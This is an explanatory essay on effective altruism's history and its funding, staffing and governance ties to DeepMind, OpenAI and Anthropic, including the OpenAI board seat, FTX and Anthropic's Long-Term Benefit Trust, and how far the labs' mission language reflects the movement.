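# Effective altruism in the AI industry, and whether developers mean what they say about making the world better

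## What is effective altruism, and why did many of its followers turn to AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity researchers in the United States, and it first focused on malaria and extreme poverty. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply its ideas. The movement has no leader and no formal membership. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, runs conferences and supports local groups but does not direct the movement.

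Many of these people now work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, some at the companies that build it. That has made a once obscure philosophy a target for the Trump administration, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). They moved from malaria to AI mostly because of an argument, and a reader can reject it at several steps.

### Bednets, pledges and careers

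Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge-fund employees, founded GiveWell in 2007 to work out how much good different charities do per dollar. The differences were enormous. GiveWell estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. *Effective altruism in depth* compares this with the $1 million or more that the British and American governments will typically spend to save a life.

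Effective altruism combined this arithmetic with a moral argument from the philosopher Peter Singer. He asks his readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that they ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argues that a child dying of a preventable disease far away has the same claim on them, because distance makes no moral difference. The writer David Edmonds credits this thought experiment with directly inspiring Giving What We Can, in a passage reprinted in *David Edmonds's biography of Parfit is out*, a post on the movement's forum.

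The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities, as Forlini recounts in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Two years later MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill emailed colleagues in October 2011 to complain that the current term for people like them was "do-gooder" and that "it sucks". He and over a dozen others then tried combinations of words until they settled on "effective altruism". In 2012 the new Centre for Effective Altruism brought both organisations together.

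The best-known advice from those years was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job and donating much of the money. Hao (2025), in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, describes a calculation from a 2013 paper by MacAskill. A graduate gets rich and pays for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would otherwise have joined. If one worker at the less effective charity does one unit of good, these two do 20. Had the graduate taken the charity job, half of the benefit would have come about anyway, so the graduate would have added only half a unit. In this example, the donor therefore does forty times as much good as the charity worker.

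Hao reasonably calls these inputs arbitrary, but the movement kept using the method in its later work, counting only what happens because of a person's choice and then comparing the options. The method's most famous practitioner was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said that MacAskill had persuaded him over lunch to take up earning to give. He built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of the movement's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, another page on the movement's website, now acknowledges that early followers sometimes overemphasised earning to give, and presents it as one option among many.

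### The argument that leads to AI

The argument starts from the idea that a life matters equally wherever it is, so a donor in Ohio has no reason to favor people in Ohio. Many followers extended this concern to animals, nearly 10 billion of which live and die on American factory farms each year, and to people not yet born. Far more people may live in the future than have lived so far, and someone who dies in a catastrophe in 2150 loses as much as someone who dies in one today. Longtermism, which not everyone in the movement accepts, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

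Effective altruists compare safe bets with long shots by expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives saved, so by this rule it is better than a certainty of saving 50. The founders also proposed choosing problems that are large in scale, tractable (meaning that extra effort would help) and neglected. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually do the easiest and most useful things, and most of those are done by the time the ten-thousandth person joins.

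Someone who puts impartiality towards the future together with expected value will soon be thinking about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. An illustrative example shows why. Imagine a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. There are about 8 billion people alive, so the project saves 8,000 lives in expectation:

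8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 a life, saving 8,000 people with bednets would cost $44 million. If the project costs less than that, it is the better buy, even without counting future people. Now suppose, again only for illustration, that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The same one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk then saves another million lives in expectation, far more than bednets would save for the same money.

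In a 2018 talk, MacAskill named three priorities for the movement: global health, factory farming and existential risks. He and others counted pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI among the existential risks. AI stood out because the stakes were high and few people were working on the problem. The leading developers say they are trying to build systems that match or outdo people at every task. *Effective altruism in depth* argues that such systems could transform the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that in the worst case people would have as little control over their future as chimpanzees now have over theirs. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue human values even when they are more capable than people. According to the same introduction, only a few thousand researchers are working on it, while hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, are making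 AI more powerful.

The case is weaker on tractability than on scale and neglect, because it is much harder to say how much one more researcher or one more million dollars would lower the risk.

### Can anyone know the probabilities?

GiveWell can check its bednet figure against controlled trials, but nobody can run a trial on human extinction. The "one in a million" above is therefore a guess without data, and the conclusion is extremely sensitive to it. The table keeps the same imaginary $44 million project and changes only that guess.

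| Assumed cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved among 8 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $550 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $5,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $550,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $5.5 million |

The project ranges from ten times better than bednets to a thousand times worse, and a donor could not observe which row is right. Large future populations make this problem worse, because enough future people can outweigh any probability, however small. Hao is referring to this when she writes that existential risks dominate the calculation "no matter how improbable" they are.

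*Frequent questions & honest objections* replies that refusing to estimate is also a choice, and often a bad one. Someone who funds only what trials can measure has in effect valued the prevention of nuclear war at nothing. The paper recommends making a rough estimate, spelling out step by step how the work is supposed to help, and then revising. People in the movement can point to one success with this approach. As early as 2014, when governments spent little on preparing for pandemics, they argued that a large one was likely within our lifetimes.

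This seems right, but it shows only that people have to make some estimate. It doesn't make any particular estimate trustworthy, and one good call about pandemics is not much of a track record. A better reply is to drop the tiny probabilities. Many people who work on AI risk think the chance of catastrophe within their own lifetimes is several percent or more. Even at 1%, the expected loss is 80 million people now living, so the argument no longer needs a trillion descendants. The disagreement then becomes a more ordinary one about how likely the catastrophe is and whether a given piece of work makes it less likely.

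An estimate of how much someone's work reduces the risk from AI could be wrong in size, and the work could even increase the risk. Effective altruists use the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that someone's actions set off a race between companies or countries and bring powerful AI sooner. A person who joins an AI company to make its products safer may also help it build them faster. This is probably the most serious objection to joining the industry on expected-value grounds, and no one has the data to settle it.

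### Older circles

Worry about AI is older than effective altruism. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, were writing about machines more intelligent than people years before Giving What We Can existed. Both had roots in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Yudkowsky's essays drew together the rationalists, a community around the website LessWrong whose members try to reason with less bias and like to put probabilities on their beliefs. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and say effective altruism heavily influenced its later course.

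Rationalists share an interest in thinking well, which doesn't commit them to helping anyone. Transhumanists share a hope about technology. Effective altruists need to agree only that helping others matters and that, other things being equal, doing more good is better than doing less, so in principle they could all abandon AI as a cause if they found a better one. In practice, people often belong to more than one of these groups. The effective altruism movement's website lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI, among its examples of effective altruism in practice.

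Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that AI was the movement's real agenda from the start and that it used global poverty to attract people. She cites forum posts as evidence. In 2011 an influential member of Giving What We Can advised talking about "lives saved" in public and letting "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that existential risk dwarfs global poverty for anyone who takes the arguments about it seriously. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it brought people to "the actual plot".

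These posts establish that several leading figures had reached the AI conclusion well before 2016, when 80,000 Hours ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. (Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to the movement, gives away the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025.) The posts also show that some people wanted to keep quiet about it. They are much weaker evidence that the concern for poverty was fake. In the same 2012 message, MacAskill called saving a life in the developing world a good thing to do. Money also kept going there. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health and development has for many years received much more than AI (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants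 to tell its own story*, 2026). Robinson has an obvious interest in saying so, but Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, supports the claim with a figure of $1.4 billion given to charities that GiveWell expects to save over 340,000 lives.

### Who effective altruists are now

The latest survey of the movement, from 2024, drew 2,078 respondents. Participation was voluntary, and no one knows how well the respondents represent the movement as a whole. Of those who answered, 68.8% were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left politically, and the average age was 32.4, according to figures Forlini cites.

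About 1,850 of them also rated causes, and Ballan summarises the answers in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. Poverty had led clearly in 2015. The movement has not turned entirely to AI, since respondents said on average that it should give 36.6% of its resources to people alive now or soon, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to animals.

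Respondents' level of involvement predicted their priorities better than any other factor. Highly involved people rated AI risks higher and poverty lower than casual followers did. Weiss-Blatt would attribute this to recruitment, while a defender of the movement would say that people who hear the arguments at length tend to find them convincing. The survey is consistent with both explanations, and also with a third, that people who care about AI find more reason to stay.

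Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, were an obvious place to work for people who had come to see AI as the most important problem and their careers as their main way of doing good. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini, grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014. Followers of effective altruism took jobs at all three, and donors close to the movement funded some of this work.

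All three companies also say they want their technology to benefit humanity, which sounds much like effective altruism and may or may not have come from it. What did the movement's people, money and arguments change in the industry? And do AI developers mean what they say in public about doing good?

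## How did effective altruists come to fund, staff and advise the AI labs?

Effective altruists influenced the frontier labs through funding, jobs and board seats, and their role grew with each new company. They had almost nothing to do with starting DeepMind, joined OpenAI once it was running, and supplied much of Anthropic's early money and all five of its first trustees.

### DeepMind came too early

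Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when Giving What We Can was about a year old. The effective altruism movement did not yet have a name, and it had no AI funders or career advisers to send people to labs.

The older circles around Bostrom and Yudkowsky did play a part. Legg had come across worries about superintelligence in the writing of Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and he spent months reading and commenting on LessWrong. He and Hassabis met the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, an important early backer, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, also invested early in DeepMind and advised it. Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded him in 2009 that advanced AI could be dangerous.

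Tallinn's investment in DeepMind was closer to a private investment by one rationalist reader than one by effective altruism, though he later became one of the largest donors to work on existential risk. Ordinary venture capital firms and Elon Musk also invested. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. After that, DeepMind didn't need philanthropists' money, and Google decided who ran it. The movement could still supply staff, and some of DeepMind's safety researchers take part in it.

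### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before, held a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Hassabis, Legg, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended, as did Toby Ord of Giving What We Can and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Musk gave $10 million for this research, and Open Philanthropy later added about $1.2 million. An academic could now work on AI risk with grant money and respectable colleagues.

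Eleven months later Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, with Sutskever as research director and $1 billion in pledges. The conference probably helped, but that is a weak reason to credit effective altruists with founding the company. Musk was already warning about AI in 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter, and neither he nor Altman belonged to the movement.

The movement began funding OpenAI in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and now ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy took no shares in return for the grant.

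Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and less from how OpenAI used the money. It thought that a few leading AI research organisations would shape both safety work and policy, and that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also thought that OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks if AI that could transform the world arrived within 20 years. It doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead in this field, so it preferred to be close to the people making decisions. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

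OpenAI at first stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement remaining between them. In its published reasons for the grant, it did not consider that the money might speed up the technology it was worried about, which is a strange omission for a funder that cared so much about consequences.

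Open Philanthropy disclosed some very close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this, but in choosing OpenAI it relied on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked there.

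Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI was mainly getting the endorsement of the biggest safety funder. Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the risks of AI, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

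Hoffman's reading fits a later account from a commenter who knew about the deal. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the movement's forum, the commenter described Altman's offer as a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not". OpenAI apparently didn't need to sell a board seat to raise the money.

According to the same discussion, Karnofsky used the seat to encourage OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but it is hard to tell how much difference a single director made. He left in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. She and Tasha McCauley, another director with ties to the movement, were among the four who removed Altman in November 2023. He returned a few days later, and many people in the industry blamed effective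 altruism for his removal.

### Careers inside the labs

Once 80,000 Hours had put AI at the top of its list, it needed jobs to recommend to people who agreed. Universities had few posts in AI safety, while the labs paid well and had the computing power. In 2017 it interviewed Amodei on its podcast about OpenAI and how to enter the field. A year later it presented machine learning engineering as a fast route to useful work. One of its examples was Daniel Ziegler, who had left a doctorate at Stanford and joined OpenAI's safety team. Its job board listed openings at OpenAI, DeepMind and, later, Anthropic.

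The advice to work at AI labs rested on the same counterfactual reasoning as earning to give. If one person turns down an engineering job, the lab will hire someone else, so refusing barely slows it down. Someone who cares about safety can take the job, do research that others would have neglected, and perhaps change a few colleagues' minds.

But if the next applicant would have done nearly the same work, taking the job does little good as well as little harm. If the applicant is so able that the safety work would not have happened without them, the company also gains from that ability, and it may find commercial uses for what they discover.

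In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements about which of two attempts at a task is better. They wanted systems that would do what people want even when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, and the commercial race followed. Christiano has defended the work, arguing partly that others would soon have done something similar. That is plausible, since the idea is fairly simple, but anyone at a lab could defend almost any research the same way.

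Some people in the movement therefore think that the staff it sent to OpenAI had a far greater effect than the $30 million it gave, and that the effect was harmful. One guess from inside the movement is that the staff brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, but nobody has data that could confirm this.

The regret became more public in 2024, after several safety researchers left OpenAI and journalists revealed that the company had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. That July, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board. 80,000 Hours declined, saying that the only OpenAI jobs it listed were in areas such as safety and security, and that it still thought people could do a lot of good in them.

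### Anthropic's first money

Anthropic's founders came from the same small circle of people connected to the OpenAI grant. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined their new company, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

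Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he once wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. In ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and now its chief science officer, recalls that he and Amodei first bonded as doctoral students in a shared car, talking about which charitable causes could do the most good. Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th to sign the pledge and had been married to MacAskill. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company's leaders have sometimes played down these links.

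Amodei approached Tallinn for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. Anthropic named the other investors as Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit with roots in the movement. Moskovitz made his investment personally, separately from Open Philanthropy's grants, and also attended board meetings as a non-voting observer.

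Anthropic's second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million when the company had about 40 staff. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round, and about $500 million of it came from his companies. Anthropic also listed as investors Tallinn, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

People close to effective altruism led Anthropic's first two funding rounds and supplied most of the $704 million raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total Anthropic has raised at $141 billion, so those rounds account for about 0.5% of it. But the early money mattered more than its share suggests, because Anthropic used it to train its first models, and Google and Amazon would not invest billions until it had trained good ones.

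Moskovitz and Tallinn are no longer comfortable with what they funded. In early 2025, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari, moved their Anthropic stake, worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. When the company went public in November 2026, he told *The New York Times*, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He wants Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. Tallinn went further in December, saying of AI training that "that process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

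### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh the company's stated purpose alongside shareholders' profits. This protects them legally if they put safety ahead of profit, but the public cannot remove a director who never does. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to address that lack of accountability.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold Class T shares, which have no economic value but let them elect and remove some directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls this the company's main innovation on the usual public benefit form. The trust's share of the board was to grow in stages to a majority within four years. Anthropic had included an earlier version, then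 called a committee, in the documents for Tallinn's 2021 round.

Because the trust's design was experimental, Anthropic added a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search and named them in 2023. All five had some link to effective altruism.

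| First trustee | Position in 2023 | Link to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director at GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | Her charity has long received GiveWell funding |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism |
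| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank | Once worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford |

These links differ greatly in strength. Robinson worked for the movement itself, while Bahl ran a health charity that the movement's researchers rated highly. But a company looking for five people who understood AI's effects on society could easily have found some outside this network.

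By October 2026 only Shah was left. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat had been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined the trust in January (Anthropic, 2026), left to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Trustees may not own shares in Anthropic, but evidently they can go on to work there, and a trustee who hopes for a job has a reason not to annoy management.

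Existing trustees pick new ones, though Anthropic says they consult the company, so it would be wrong to describe the trust in late 2026 as effective altruists supervising Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body. The directors it has elected give the same impression. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists them as Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan of the drugmaker Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was vacant, which left the board with three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive breaking ties.

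The founders also kept a great deal of power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a company controlled by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The trust still elects most of the board, but according to Mowshowitz, founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. The seven founders are therefore probably the people best placed to make Anthropic put safety before growth.

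### FTX

Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic from a fortune that was largely other people's money. FTX collapsed in November 2022, seven months after the funding round, when it could not pay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits. Prosecutors showed that Bankman-Fried had spent billions of dollars of customers' money on investments, donations and property. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

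Bankman-Fried never had much say at Anthropic. Amodei has said that he gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board. The lawyers handling FTX's bankruptcy sold the stake in two parts in 2024, for about $880 million in March and about $450 million in June, which together came to more than twice what FTX had paid. They used the proceeds to repay creditors. The shares went to ordinary investors, including a fund from Abu Dhabi, so the effective altruism movement gained nothing from its largest single investment in a frontier lab. The buyers did extremely well, since the stock market valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion two and a half years later.

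The damage to effective altruism went well beyond the lost money. Bankman-Fried had set up the FTX Future Fund in early 2022 to give huge sums to longtermist causes, with MacAskill as an adviser. Its whole team resigned as the exchange failed, and many people never received grants they had counted on. Charities in the movement later agreed to return about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate. Two of the fund's staff moved to the labs, Leopold Aschenbrenner to OpenAI and Avital Balwit to Anthropic.

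Before the collapse, a founder who mentioned effective altruism sounded generous and perhaps a little odd to outsiders. Afterwards, the founder had to explain Bankman-Fried, and many people stopped using the label. The movement was still recovering in August 2026, when *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) described the money that might soon reach it from share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI. If that money arrives, the movement's finances will again depend on one industry, this time one whose risks it tries to judge.

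### Would these companies exist without effective altruism?

DeepMind and OpenAI would almost certainly exist without effective altruism. OpenAI had been running for more than a year when Open Philanthropy's grant arrived. The commenter in the forum discussion of the board seat reread messages from 2016, talked to Karnofsky, and put the chance that OpenAI would not have started at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next round and set up its for-profit arm a little before 2019, or its first donors would have given more.

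It is harder to know whether the grant helped OpenAI succeed. Another participant in that discussion compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and one ball in a hundred is a spectacular model that attracts big investors. The chance of at least one such model after n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so the effect of an extra $30 million depends on how much money the lab already has.

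| Other money | Chance of success without the grant | Chance with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% |

OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion, which would put it in the last row. But OpenAI has since said it received less than $45 million from Musk and somewhat more than $90 million from all its other donors, so its real position is closer to the middle row. The numbers in the urn are invented, and the first commenter replied that investors will often back a lab based on a good story and smaller milestones. That seems right, and it makes the true effect smaller than ten percentage points, though not zero.

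Effective altruism's role is hardest to judge at Anthropic. People who think it was decisive can point out that the movement's donors led both early funding rounds, that several founders and early employees shared its ideas, and that 80,000 Hours sent the company applicants. Anthropic was also founded on the argument, which effective altruists had spent years making, that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that careful people should be at the forefront of developing it.

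Ordinary venture capital could have replaced much of the money. The founders had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's breakthrough language model of 2020, and investors in 2021 and 2022 were giving hundreds of millions of dollars to AI start-ups with weaker track records. Schmidt, who had no particular tie to the movement, invested in the first round, and Google invested about $300 million soon after FTX collapsed. The founders would probably have found investors for some company, though those investors might have been less patient with safety research and less willing to accept a trust that could one day outvote them.

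It is much less clear who deserves the credit, or the blame, for the founders' worries about AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued that AI was dangerous before the movement existed, and Musk's fear of what Google might do with DeepMind had more to do with OpenAI's founding than any grant. If these people count as effective altruists, the movement helped shape all three labs rather than only OpenAI and Anthropic. People in the movement are not always consistent about this. They count GiveWell, which dates from 2007, among their achievements, but some say Yudkowsky's influence on Legg came too early to be theirs. One reason to treat the two differently is that GiveWell's founders later embraced the movement and Legg never did. But if the movement takes pride in Bostrom's book, it should also accept some responsibility for the companies his readers started.

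Anthropic probably would not exist in anything like its present form without effective altruism. Its founders might well have left OpenAI anyway, and someone would have paid them to build large models. But without the movement, they would have been less likely to find each other, to leave as a group over safety, or to raise their first $700 million mostly from people who shared their fears.

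## How much of the labs' language about benefiting humanity comes from effective altruism?

Little of the labs' general language about benefiting humanity comes from effective altruism. Technology companies made such promises for years before the movement existed, and DeepMind and OpenAI followed their example. The movement influenced the labs' more specific ideas about the very long run, permanent disasters and races between developers. OpenAI put some of these ideas into its Charter in 2018, and Anthropic has used them since its early days.

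A phrase like "improving people's lives" fits almost any product, so readers can't tell from it where a company got its ideas. Clearer signs of effective altruism are equal concern for future people, a search for the best possible outcome and a focus on existential risk.

### An older habit

Google's unofficial motto from about 2000 was "Don't be evil". Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote to investors in 2004 that Google would do better in the long term by doing good things for the world, even if it gave up some short-term profit. Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's investors in 2012 that he had built the company to accomplish a social mission. By 2014 such claims were so familiar that the television comedy *Silicon Valley* showed one start-up founder after another promising to make the world a better place with obscure software.

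Concern for humanity as a whole predates effective altruism. The Rockefeller Foundation, set up in 1913 with an oil fortune, stated its purpose as promoting "the well-being of mankind throughout the world".

In *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes an industry that could profess grand visions of a better future while ignoring the homeless people outside its offices. She thinks effective altruism suited Silicon Valley perfectly because it offered a rigorous way to pursue an ambition people there already had. Its followers also brought new terms into the labs, such as "AI timeline" for how soon someone expects a milestone and "p(doom)" for the probability of catastrophe. Hao notes that the terms remained in use after many people dropped the movement's label. But they are insider jargon, and none of the three labs uses them in its mission statement.

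DeepMind's language is the closest to the older habit. For years its mission was to "solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Welcome to DeepMind*. It is now to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI*. Google DeepMind's page about itself expresses the hope to "improve billions of people's lives", as a company with billions of users might be expected to do. The page mentions safety but not extinction or future generations. Shane Legg was worried about superintelligence before he co-founded the company, but the slogan does not include those worries.

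### OpenAI in 2015 and 2018

OpenAI (2015) announced that it would develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Elon Musk, who did not belong to the effective altruism movement, had sent Sam Altman a draft containing the same phrase three days earlier, though "most likely" sounds like someone comparing options by expected value. Musk's draft also had the phrase "in the spirit of liberty", and in the final version OpenAI called AI "an extension of individual human wills". This libertarian language is hard to reconcile with the view, common among effective altruists, that some discoveries in AI might be too dangerous to spread.

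The announcement originally limited how widely OpenAI would spread its technology. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day it came out, including its call for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. In the version on the website in 2026, the phrase ends with "as possible", without "safely". The edit removed the sentence's only limit, though someone may just have been tidying an awkward phrase.

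Effective altruists had much more influence at OpenAI by the time it published its Charter in April 2018. Holden Karnofsky had been on the board for about a year. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

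OpenAI's promise in its Charter to help a rival win is unusual for a company, but it makes sense for someone who cares about the outcome and doesn't mind who brings it about, as an effective altruist is supposed to. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published, which moved it closer to Open Philanthropy's view. It credited "many people internal and external to OpenAI" with feedback but did not name them, so the movement's part in the drafting is an inference from timing and content. OpenAI cited the promise again in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but left it out of its new principles in 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

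### Anthropic's long run

The first of the seven company values in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* is to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which is a concise statement of longtermism. Several of the others, such as being good to users and doing the simple thing that works, could be the values of any start-up.

Anthropic adopted this kind of language in its legal purpose a little later. Willison (2026) compared the company's Delaware certificates of incorporation. In 2021 its purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". This looks like a lawyer's phrase, since Delaware's law on public benefit corporations lists cultural and technological benefits among the acceptable ones. Every later certificate up to 2024 used "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead,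 and Anthropic kept that purpose when it prepared to sell shares to the public.

The link to effective altruism is most direct in *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith's document describing how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* gives the company's mission as ensuring "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Karnofsky, who also contributed to the document, popularised the term "transformative AI" at Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith used to work. The document adds that humanity can get some things wrong in this transition but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes", which is close to the definition of existential risk.

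Anthropic talks differently to investors. It warned them in its share offering that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Mowshowitz found the references brief, and thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible and playing down its willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic talked about extinction mainly to impress investors, it would presumably have said more about it there.

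| Phrase | Used by | Likeliest origin |
|---|---|---|
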